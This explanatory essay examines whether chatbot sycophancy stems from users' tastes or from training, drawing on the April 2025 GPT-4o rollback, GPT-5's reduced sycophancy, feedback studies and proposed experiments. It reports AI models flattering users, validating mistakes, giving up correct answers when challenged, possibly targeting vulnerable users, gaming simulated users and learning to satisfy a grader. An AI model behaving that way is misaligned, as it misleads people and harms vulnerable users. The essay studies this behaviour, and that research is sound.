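With a 2/98 mix, the average hardly changes, but the few type A users get almost constant agreement. Attracting more of them raises the average without changing how the model treats any individual. A model that recognizes its users' tastes can therefore be extremely sycophantic to some of them even if its users are representative of the public. Real training would probably not reach these figures, and real users are rarely labeled as clearly as the simulated ones.

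*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained models with simulated users they could game, and found that safety training could reduce or increase harmful behavior, depending on the design of the environment. Simulated users who wanted encouragement gave lower rewards to replies that hedged or deflected and higher rewards to replies that asked questions. Meta's real users tended not to give thumbs or hearts to questions, so simulated users may not click as real users do.

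The evidence from real conversations is suggestive at most. Anthropic found that disempowerment potential increased with signs of vulnerability, attachment to Claude and dependence on it. This pattern would appear if a model had learned to target susceptible users, but also if it treated everyone alike and vulnerable people asked for validation more often.

### Praise and complaints in public chat logs

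Users react in their messages far more often than they click a rating button. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labeled 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of chats from the Chatbot Arena website. Feedback made up more than half of users' messages late in conversations. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request, and praise was rare. About 80% of thumbs ratings for Claude were positive. The products and periods differ, but the contrast suggests that the balance of approval and disapproval depends heavily on how people give feedback.

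Praise is also an unreliable sign of a good reply. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising models for answering requests that the models should have refused. Some users in LMSYS praised a model to coax it into further harmful replies rather than to express satisfaction.

Detecting feedback automatically adds more noise. A language model that sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither matched the human labels only 55% of the time on full conversations. Using the content of complaints in another model's training helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

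Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had two models revise replies from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model resolved the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller one did so 53% and 26% of the time. AI judges often missed the improvement. When only the revision informed by the complaint solved the problem, the judge preferred it in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

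These results support the decision by Don-Yehiya and colleagues to use complaints and leave out praise. They also kept only complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question, and 47.9% passed. The rest included personal requirements, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A company that trains on all complaints will partly teach its model the needs of the people who complain.

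Users' complaints can also be wrong. In the tests on real conversations, a revision counted as successful if it addressed the complaint, even though the researchers couldn't always verify that it was correct. The filter may have removed some mistaken complaints, but a revision that abandoned a right answer after "That's wrong" could still have counted as successful. Training on unchecked complaints could therefore teach models to give in even when users wanted the truth but were mistaken.

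## What happened when products became more or less sycophantic

An OpenAI update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic in April 2025, and in August the company released a model that was much less sycophantic. Both changes reached users within days, too quickly for the users themselves to have changed much, so they show that a developer can increase or reduce sycophancy without a change in its users.

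### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI revised its personality and helpfulness several times over the next year, each time testing many small changes separately before combining them. The April update changed how the company used feedback, added fresher data and altered memory, the feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own.

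The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

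*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the update got through testing. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

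The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too quick to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's launch process included no sycophancy test that could have backed up this impression, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI went with the users' response and launched HH.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

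### Users' tastes and the weight OpenAI gave them

Self-selection can't explain the jump in sycophancy, because ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users were largely the same people before and after the launch. The training had changed, partly by giving more influence to what users liked, so users' tastes are still part of the explanation.

In an invented example that separates the two parts, the primary reward scores a correction 0.3 points above an agreeable reply, while the thumbs reward scores the agreeable reply 0.4 points above the correction. As in the earlier examples, the starting model agrees 20% of the time and β is 0.1.

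| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs reward | Reward gap in favor of agreement | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −0.30 | 1% |
| 70% | 30% | −0.09 | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.05 | 29% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.19 | 63% |

Users have the same preferences in every row. Weakening the primary reward also raises agreement by itself. With an even split, agreement would rise from 1% to 5% even if the thumbs reward didn't depend on agreement, and users' liking for agreement would account for only the rest of the rise to 29%. OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights or a sycophancy score for either version, so we can't use it to do this calculation for the real update.

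The A/B test is evidence that ChatGPT's users liked HH, but not that they liked it because it flattered them. The candidates also differed in science, coding and what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call fuzzier traits, such as intuition. The test included only people who already used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether they liked HH more than paid raters or the general public would have.

The report about return visits is more directly relevant to self-selection, because the user-demand explanation depends on sycophancy changing who stays. A higher average return rate doesn't quite show this, since the mix of users stays the same if everyone comes back slightly more often. The mix shifts towards people who like agreement only if sycophancy raises their return rate more than other people's, and the employees described the overall result but not which users accounted for it.

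It is also unclear why the complaints differed so much from the test results. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This explanation implies that people enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it, which is plausible. But the complaints began almost at once, and daily return visits are already a somewhat longer-term measure than clicks.

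The people who complained may not have been typical. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 10,000 posted a complaint, there would be 50,000 complaints. Publicity added to the complaints. According to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek outlet To Vima, people on X and Reddit began baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers. One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT said they might be closer to that than they realized.

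### Sycophancy before the update

The rollback restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too flattering. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

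The thumbs reward added in April therefore can't be the whole cause. Earlier user feedback could also have contributed. People involved in the training told the Journal that researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on the users' choices. OpenAI's first statement also lists thumbs among the signals it uses to shape its models, without suggesting that they were new. The April update probably increased an influence that users already had on GPT-4o.

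To Vima also reports that OpenAI staff credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. That is some evidence that people liked the model, but ChatGPT also gained new features over those two years, and it's impossible to tell from user growth alone which quality attracted people.

People outside ChatGPT's own audience seem to have liked the March version as well. Latent Space's *Please stop forcing Clippy on those who want Anton*, a commentary on the episode, puts it 123 points above the original GPT-4o in a public ranking of chatbots. On the Elo scale that the ranking uses, the expected share of votes in a direct comparison is

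1 / (1 + 10^(−123/400)) = 67%.

If voters on a comparison site also preferred the more flattering version, the preference doesn't depend on who chooses to use ChatGPT. But that version was also better at math and coding, and the ranking doesn't separate the votes it won for flattery from those it won for ability.

OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that collected two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a model and used them to test five models. Four of the five became more agreeable when given the earlier conversation as context, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. Better memory could therefore have made ChatGPT more sycophantic even if its rewards had not changed. The effect might be strongest for frequent users, because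 the system has the most information about them, and it would then look as if those users had asked for more flattery.

### Mikhail Parakhin's account

Four days after the launch, a former Microsoft executive offered a different explanation. Mikhail Parakhin had led AI work on the search engine Bing and worked closely with OpenAI. He wrote on X that the first plan for a memory feature let users see and edit the profiles the system had written about them. People reacted angrily to entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he added.

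The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* treats Parakhin's remark about profiles as an account of ChatGPT's history. But the software developer Simon Willison (2025) presents it as a comment on Bing, and Latent Space says it is unclear how far Parakhin speaks for OpenAI. Neither of OpenAI's own accounts mentions angry reactions to profiles. The remark is better evidence of how one experienced developer understood the problem than of what caused the April update.

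If Parakhin is right, developers added flattery because users couldn't bear criticism. That is a kind of user demand, but it doesn't require unusual users. Parakhin says he was badly upset when his team showed him his own profile, even though he was building the product and not looking to it for approval. Resenting an unrequested diagnosis is also different from wanting praise, so a developer could hide the profiles and still train the chatbot to be candid about a business plan.

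Parakhin also said that turning memory off doesn't undo the training, and that keeping a second, more direct model would be too expensive. If he is right, cost is one reason people who want candor get the same flattery as everyone else.

### A less sycophantic model

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI graded replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies from the standard version were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

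The A/B result is strong evidence that a developer can remove much of a chatbot's sycophancy while its users stay the same. It is weak evidence about where the sycophancy came from, because a penalty can suppress a behavior whatever its cause. The size of the fall is less certain because OpenAI designed the tests itself, and if the grader in the tests resembled the one in training, GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy the grader.

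When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's internal messages. He declared a "Code Orange", saying OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

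Turley's message suggests that OpenAI's managers believed the less validating model was reducing engagement. They had far better data than outsiders, but they were also explaining a difficult period in which competitors were improving. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no figures for how often people returned to GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o.

The protest is hard to interpret because GPT-5 changed much more than sycophancy. It chose automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning one, and had a different style and different abilities. OpenAI (2026) says that the subscribers who objected preferred GPT-4o's warmth and also wanted time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming off it. The removal was also sudden, and people can resent losing a familiar companion without wanting the next one to endorse their mistakes.

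Other users complained that ChatGPT was still too agreeable. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. One person wrote that GPT-5 agreed with everything and made their health anxiety worse by supplying illness statistics without question. Others, often isolated or dealing with trauma, sought affirmation. By a rough count of words, about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy.

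The researchers found these posts by searching for terms related to sycophancy, so the percentage doesn't apply to users in general. People's memories of particular versions are also unreliable evidence. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account.

### Warmer revisions and the end of GPT-4o

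OpenAI soon made GPT-5 friendlier. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Those tests would have missed unearned praise if they measured only agreement with false claims. The developer who started the thread soon complained that "Great question!" was appearing in replies where it hadn't before.

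OpenAI says feedback from the subscribers who had wanted GPT-4o back also "directly shaped" its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This is a documented case of a self-selected group changing a product through public protest as well as ratings. The subscribers got more warmth and more choice, but OpenAI doesn't say whether sycophancy also increased.

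*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman told employees in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback, which had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The article also says that relying on this feedback had significantly increased the daily user count on OpenAI's internal dashboards, and that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst of the side effects. OpenAI evidently saw a commercial benefit in learning from users even after the rollback. The daily figures can't show how much of that benefit came from flattery and how much from replies that were better in other ways.

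OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-5.2 got a more conversational default personality in January 2026, then a more "measured and grounded" tone less than three weeks later. In March, two updates to GPT-5.3 cut unnecessary caveats and reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…". According to the notes, user feedback led to the first March update. The notes describe style but give no sycophancy rates, so we can't tell from them whether sycophancy returned as the tone became warmer.

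OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement.

The 0.1% figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o. Only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid that much, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Some people who liked GPT-4o's manner may have been content with the warmer GPT-5.2. But some of those who stayed preferred GPT-4o for creative work, so they weren't necessarily there for the sycophancy.

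GPT-4o's remaining users show that tastes differ and that people sort themselves when a company offers a choice. This sorting could make a product more sycophantic if the company kept retraining each model on its own users, as in the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues. OpenAI instead closed GPT-4o, even though its most devoted users plainly wanted it, so demand did not settle the outcome. According to people briefed on the decision, one reason was that the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

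### Companion apps, coding tools and business services

If sycophancy follows users' tastes, it should be higher in products whose users seek comfort than in those whose users want working code. Few people depend on a coding assistant the way some users depended on Replika, an app for creating AI friends that ran on an OpenAI model before ChatGPT existed. Replika's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

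A simple comparison of such products would still be misleading, because their users ask about different things. Suppose two products run on the same model, which is sycophantic in 30% of personal conversations and 5% of technical ones. A companion app where 90% of conversations are personal would have an overall rate of 27.5%, while a coding tool where 5% are personal would have a rate of about 6%. The companion app looks more than four times as sycophantic, although both products would treat the same question identically.

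Sending the same questions to both products removes this problem but leaves differences in training, system prompts and memory. Latent Space contrasts designing a chatbot as a chatty, supportive friend with designing it as a concise tool, and notes that developers had begun to train separate versions for chat. It adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked only 20th in the public vote but did much better on a coding test. A company can train a coding model by rewarding programs that run, which doesn't require anyone's approval. The resulting model might flatter less even if programmers enjoy flattery as much as other users do.

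A business often chooses and pays for the chatbot that its staff or customers use, so the product's survival depends less on whether those people enjoy the conversation. Businesses that build on a model also add their own instructions, and may use a different version from the public. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, for instance, it made no change at that time for developers who used its models through their own software.

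Any difference between products would add to a tendency they share, since all 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared leaned towards the user's side. Comparing two groups of customers within one product avoids some of these problems. OpenAI did this with free and paying users in its A/B tests of GPT-5, and sycophancy fell by a similar proportion in both groups. But the system card gives only the percentage falls, not how common sycophancy was in each group beforehand. Even with those rates, researchers would need to adjust for what each group asked about before concluding that one attracts more flattery than the other.

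## Studies that would separate the two explanations

Five kinds of study could help separate the explanations. The table shows what each would find if one cause were mainly responsible, and it includes common human taste as a third possible cause.

| Test | User demand | Training artifact | Common human taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one model on feedback from different groups | Long-term users' feedback produces the most sycophantic model | The group makes little difference, and even random feedback leaves the model sycophantic | Every group's feedback raises sycophancy by a similar amount |
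| Randomly assign new users to more or less sycophantic versions | The more sycophantic version mainly keeps people who already liked agreement | Staying has little to do with liking agreement | The more sycophantic version keeps more people of every kind |
| Question the same people before and after an update | Feedback favors agreement more because different people supply it | Sycophancy changes without a matching change in anyone's taste | People who stay, leave and join all favor agreement to a similar degree |
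| Train without text or ratings from chatbots | Sycophancy stays low until the product's users give feedback | Sycophancy falls if chatbot-written data caused it and persists if pretraining did | Ratings from any group of people bring sycophancy back |
| Compare reward models with new human judgments | Reward models match users, who like agreement more than other people do | Reward models favor agreement more than the people who trained them | Reward models and all groups of people favor agreement about equally |

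### Feedback from four groups on the same replies

In the central experiment, four groups judge the same pairs of replies: paid raters, people in their first week with a chatbot, people who have used one for at least a year, and people who have stopped using one. One reply in each pair agrees with the user, and the other corrects or questions them. Researchers train a separate reward model for each group, using the same number of judgments. They then train the same SFT model with each reward model, using the same recipe and several values of β.

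For ideal training, the earlier formulas give

ln(final odds of agreeing) = ln(starting odds) + reward gap / β.

On a graph of the left-hand side against 1/β, each group's models lie on a straight line whose slope is that group's reward gap. All the lines start from the same point, which shows how sycophantic the model was before this feedback. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, paid raters prefer the agreeable reply 52.5% of the time, and long-term users prefer it 60% of the time.

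| Source of feedback | Agreement at β = 0.4 | At β = 0.2 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | 24% | 29% | 40% |
| Long-term users | 41% | 65% | 94% |

The main effect of optimization is the average rise from left to right. It reflects what the groups share, which could be a taste or an error that all the reward models make. The main effect of group is the average difference between the rows. The interaction is the widening of that difference, here from 17 points to 53, which shows that training amplifies a difference in taste. If the lines start high and stay flat, most of the sycophancy comes from pretraining or SFT.

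Researchers should look for the interaction in the log-odds rather than in percentages, because percentages bunch together near 100%. They also need at least three values of β to see whether the lines bend. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that they can bend when a few replies have extremely high rewards.

The choice of prompts also affects how sensitive a study is. With weak optimization, the change in agreement is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's agreement rate. A prompt on which the model agrees half the time is therefore about 25 times as sensitive as one on which it agrees 1% of the time.

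Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. In one, researchers replace the raters' judgments with coin tosses, so any sycophancy that consistently remains can't come from these raters' preferences. In the other, they randomly divide all the raters into four groups and repeat the training, which shows how much the models differ when the groups have the same tastes.

If some groups compare replies less carefully than others, that could hide differences in what they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that users who compare two replies in ChatGPT have no obligation or incentive to judge consistently. If users prefer agreement 65% of the time but a third of them click at random, they will choose it 60% of the time overall, the same as attentive raters with a weaker preference. Paying every group equally and including some pairs with an obviously bad reply, to detect random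 clicking, would reduce this problem.

People normally judge replies to their own messages, which a study using identical replies leaves out. Each participant should therefore also judge some replies to a question of their own. If paid raters then favor agreement as much as long-term users do, the preference depends more on whether people are judging replies to their own questions than on which group they belong to.

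About 700 independent judgments per group would usually be enough to distinguish 52.5% from 60%, but training a reward model takes thousands. At two minutes per judgment and the $12 an hour that Ibrahim and colleagues typically paid, collecting 10,000 judgments per group would cost about $16,000 in total. A university could afford this and train small open models. Finding people who have left a particular product is harder without the company's help, and those who answer an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. The company would need permission to contact them, and using real personal conversations as prompts would require consent from the people who wrote them.

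### Two partial versions of the experiment

Ali and colleagues have already used much of this design with demographic groups. Training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made models less toxic but did not detectably change their emotional awareness, which suggests that researchers must ask about sycophancy directly.

A group's average rating can also be a poor predictor of what a model will learn from that group's ratings. Conservatives rated the same replies as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet the models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness. Asking raters to compare replies avoids part of this problem, because even a generous rater has to choose one.

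Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, measured sycophancy in four open models after training them on the opinions of 13 American demographic groups, such as Democrats or people with low incomes. In the training data, the preferred reply to each Pew Research Center survey question argued for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argued for another. The researchers then tested the models on prompts that gave no sign of the group.

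Models trained with DPO on different groups' answers differed by more than chance in emotional validation and in how readily they gave up correct answers when challenged. Deference to a user's stated belief, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing depended mainly on the starting model. Training on Republicans' answers reduced validation in all four models, while training on Democrats' answers increased it in three. The models trained on Democrats' answers gave up fewer correct answers when challenged, so one group's preferences can increase one form of sycophancy and reduce another.

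An average score can hide such changes. In nine of the 52 DPO models, the average of seven measures hardly changed even though at least one measure shifted by more than a standard deviation. The central experiment should therefore report deference, capitulation and social sycophancy separately.

The study shows that the source of the preferences can affect sycophancy, but nobody in it rated a chatbot's replies, and the groups were not a product's users. Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once, so some differences may be due to chance. They suggest the control with randomly formed groups. Some of the change in validation may not be sycophancy, because a model that has learned a group's views on family duties will judge a family quarrel differently.

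### Who stays with a more sycophantic chatbot

A company could randomly assign each new user to either its ordinary chatbot or a less sycophantic version for several months. Before the first conversation, each person would choose between a few fixed pairs of replies, to measure how much they like agreement before the product can influence them. The company would then record who stays, how often they return and how they judge further pairs.

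Suppose 30% of new users are the type A people from the earlier examples, who like agreement, and 70% are type B. With the less sycophantic version, 60% of both types stay, so type A remains 30% of the audience. With the ordinary version, 75% of type A and 50% of type B stay, so type A grows to 39% of the audience. The ordinary version keeps slightly fewer people overall (57.5% rather than 60%), so a company looking only at average retention would miss the self-selection.

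This design could measure k, the strength of the audience's response in the feedback-loop model. If the versions' agreement rates differ by 30 percentage points, a nine-point difference in the share of type A users gives k = 0.3. After a second period with the same retention rates, the share reaches 49% and k is about 0.6, above the threshold of 0.41 at which the loop runs away in the earlier example. New users would slow the change, so researchers need to know how quickly a product replaces its users.

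There is little evidence on who keeps using a chatbot. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports that 18 people dropped out of a six-week trial of exercise-coaching chatbots. Nine of them had the version without empathy, six the standard version and three the empathetic one. If the groups were equally large, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 people and found that those who used a chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, but using it for companionship did not detectably predict who continued. Neither study measured whether people liked it when the chatbot agreed with them.

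A longer trial shows why researchers should record both ratings and return visits. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold to strongly relationship-seeking. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the four weeks, people became sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

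Seeking a relationship with users is different from agreeing with them, but users might likewise enjoy sycophancy less over time while becoming more attached to the chatbot. A two-week test could then overstate how much they enjoy sycophancy and understate how hard they find it to stop using the chatbot.

The main ethical problem is harm to the people who get the more sycophantic version. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A company can avoid adding to this risk by comparing its ordinary product with a less sycophantic version. Participants should still consent, and researchers should monitor them and stop the trial if it appears to harm them. Telling people in advance that the study concerns flattery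 would affect their behavior, but the company could say that the versions differ in style and explain the rest afterwards.

Only a company can run this study on a major product. Companies already run A/B tests, so the main drawbacks are that the study would take a long time and could lose them customers. Independent researchers could run a smaller version by offering free access to an app built on an open model, though its users might differ from ChatGPT's.

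### The same people before and after an update

Suppose approval of agreeable replies rises from 52.5% to 60% after an update. Either different people are giving feedback, or the same people have come to like agreement more. Researchers can tell which by using a panel, a group of people they question repeatedly.

| Raters | Share of ratings before | Approval before | Share of ratings after | Approval after |
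|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 70% | 54% | 70% | 57% |
| Left | 30% | 49% | – | – |
| Joined | – | – | 30% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 52.5% | 100% | 60% |

The change divides as follows:

change in taste = 0.7 × (57 − 54) = 2.1 points,

change in who rates = 0.3 × (67 − 49) = 5.4 points.

In this example, new raters account for 72% of the rise. The totals would look the same if nobody had left and everyone's approval had risen by 7.5 points. If the share of ratings from people who stayed also changes, researchers can multiply the change in those people's approval by the average of their shares before and after. They can then count the rest of the rise as a change in who rates.

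Even the three-point rise among those who stayed might not be a change in taste. Suppose half of them prefer agreeable replies 64% of the time and the other half 44%. If the first half goes from giving 50% of the group's ratings to giving 65%, the average rises from 54% to 57% although nobody has changed their mind. To rule this out, researchers have to give each person the same weight before and after the update.

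They also have to show people the same pairs of replies both times, since approval might otherwise rise because the new model writes better agreeable replies. A price change or a competitor's launch could also affect who leaves, so the company could give the update to a random half of its users first. Comparing the two halves would show how much of each part the update caused.

The update could itself change the tastes of those who stay, if they get used to agreement and begin to prefer it. The panel can detect this, but researchers have to keep paying people who leave the product so that they remain in the study. Paying 2,000 people $12 an hour for two half-hour sessions each would cost about $24,000.

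University researchers could run such a panel if a company announced its updates in advance, though they would need the company's help for the random half. The ethical risks are modest because the update would happen anyway, but linking people's judgments to their chat records requires consent and careful data protection. Nobody seems to have published such a panel for a change in sycophancy. PRISM-X showed that researchers can find raters again after two years, but about two-thirds of the original 1,500 did not take part in the follow-up.

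### Training without chatbot-written data

To find out whether sycophancy passes from older chatbots to newer ones, researchers could pay people to write replies to several thousand prompts and have a chatbot answer the same prompts. They would train copies of a base model on one set of replies or the other, then train some copies further on human judgments and others on AI judgments. The base model should predate ChatGPT or be trained on text without chatbot output. AI judgments need their own comparison because *From Constitutions to Control* found them biased towards sycophancy.

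If training on an older chatbot's replies produces more sycophancy than training on human-written ones, the source of the examples matters, but the older chatbot may have learned from its own users. A third set of replies, from a chatbot that is otherwise identical but never learned from users, would help test this. If human-written replies produce just as much sycophancy, the cause may lie in pretraining or in ordinary human politeness.

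Writing 10,000 replies at 20 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours and cost $40,000 at $12 an hour. Skilled writers would cost more, and supervisors would have to make sure the writers didn't use chatbots. Pretraining a modern model on clean text would be far more expensive, so most teams would have to use an older, weaker one. A nonprofit developer such as the Allen Institute for AI is well placed to run the experiment because it already controls every stage of training. The experiment poses little risk to users, but the writers need fair pay and a say in how developers reuse their work.

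The experiments with Flan-PaLM and Tülu 3 cover parts of this design, but neither compared human and chatbot replies to the same prompts.

### Reward models and new human judgments

The cheapest of the five studies measures whether reward models exaggerate people's liking for agreement. For each new pair of replies,

excess = probability the reward model gives to the agreeable reply − share of people who choose it.

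The new judges have to come from the same population as the people whose ratings trained the reward model, or the excess might only reflect different tastes in the two groups.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found no such excess in four reward models, but they relied on the majority vote of three people on each pair, which loses information about how strong the preference is. If 60% of people prefer the agreeable reply in every pair, it wins 65% of three-person votes. If researchers recorded only which reply scored higher, a reward model that correctly predicted 60% would pick the agreeable reply every time. Collecting twenty judgments on each of 1,000 pairs would cost about $8,000 and let researchers compare the probabilities directly.

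The next step would be to train one chatbot against the original reward model and another against a corrected one. The difference in their sycophancy would show how much came from the reward model's error. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such a correction by retraining reward models on extra pairs of replies that marked the biased reply as worse. This reduced average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% across five biases, including sycophancy.

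Anyone can run this test on public reward models, and the ethical risks are small if the prompts contain no private conversations. Companies would have to test their own reward models or give outsiders access.

### Reweighting the feedback a company already has

A company could try to correct self-selection by reweighting its feedback to match a target population. Suppose emotional conversations make up 10% of all conversations but 40% of the feedback. If users favor agreeable replies 70% of the time in emotional conversations and 50% of the time in others, the raw average is 58%. Weighting by each type's share of all conversations gives 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52%. The same method can match users to the adult population by age, country or amount of use.

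*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested this approach on public data, using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for user satisfaction. By that standard, 62.5% of replies were satisfactory. The study simulated users who clicked to give feedback more often on some topics than on others. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, the raw average was off by 2.5 points, and reweighting by topic reduced the error to less than one point.

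Reweighting failed when dissatisfied users clicked up to ten times as often as satisfied ones. The raw feedback then suggested that only 26% of replies were satisfactory, and the reweighted figure was 36%. Within each topic, the company observes only the positivity rate, which follows the earlier formula, and

share of replies with feedback = s × u + (1 − s) × d.

The company can't work out what share of users are satisfied, or how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click, because it has three unknowns and only two figures: the share of replies that get feedback and the share of that feedback that is positive. If 80% of users are satisfied, and satisfied users click 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%, the company gets feedback on 1.6% of replies and half of it is positive. It gets the same figures if 50% of users are satisfied and everyone clicks 1.6% of the time.

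Morandi and Viswanathan therefore added the assumption that dissatisfied users click roughly two and a half times as often as satisfied ones. Their estimate improved to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Over a range of simulated click rates, the error was 4 to 13 points, too large to reliably detect a shift from 52.5% to 60%. When both groups actually clicked equally often, the assumption increased the error from 2.5 points to 12.5.

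The estimate of how many users were satisfied also depends on which group is assumed to click more often. About 80% of the thumbs ratings on Claude's replies were positive. That would mean 91% of users were satisfied if dissatisfied users clicked two and a half times as often as satisfied ones, but 62% if the reverse were true.

For sycophancy, the most important trait is usually one the company hasn't measured. Two users of the same age who discuss the same topics may differ in how much they enjoy flattery, and the one who enjoys it more may click more often. Weighting by age and topic doesn't correct for that difference.

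Reweighting also can't recover the views of people who never rate. If 20% of users never do, and the others favor agreeable replies 60% of the time, the figure for all users could be from 48% to 68%. People who have left the product are missing altogether. Surveying a random sample of current and former users would give the company information about both groups.

### A precedent from newspapers

Economists have faced a similar problem in studying political bias in the press. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro asked whether American newspapers lean left or right because of their readers or their owners.

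Gentzkow and Shapiro first found 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other in Congress in 2005. Republicans, for example, preferred "death tax" and Democrats "estate tax". They then scored 433 newspapers by whether the language in their news coverage was more like a Republican's or a Democrat's.

To estimate demand, they compared the circulation of 290 newspapers across zip codes in the same market. Their model assumes that

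value to a reader = other qualities − γ × (newspaper's slant − reader's preferred slant)²,

where γ measures how much readers dislike a mismatch. The bliss-point formula for sycophancy has the same shape. Right-leaning newspapers did sell relatively better in more Republican zip codes. From this pattern, Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated the slant that would earn each newspaper the most profit. On average it was 0.460 on their index, close to the actual average of 0.473.

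They also compared newspapers that had the same owner but different readers. Readers' politics explained about 22% of the variation in slant within states, while owners explained about 4%, and the owners' true share could be zero. Much of the remaining variation is probably error in the index.

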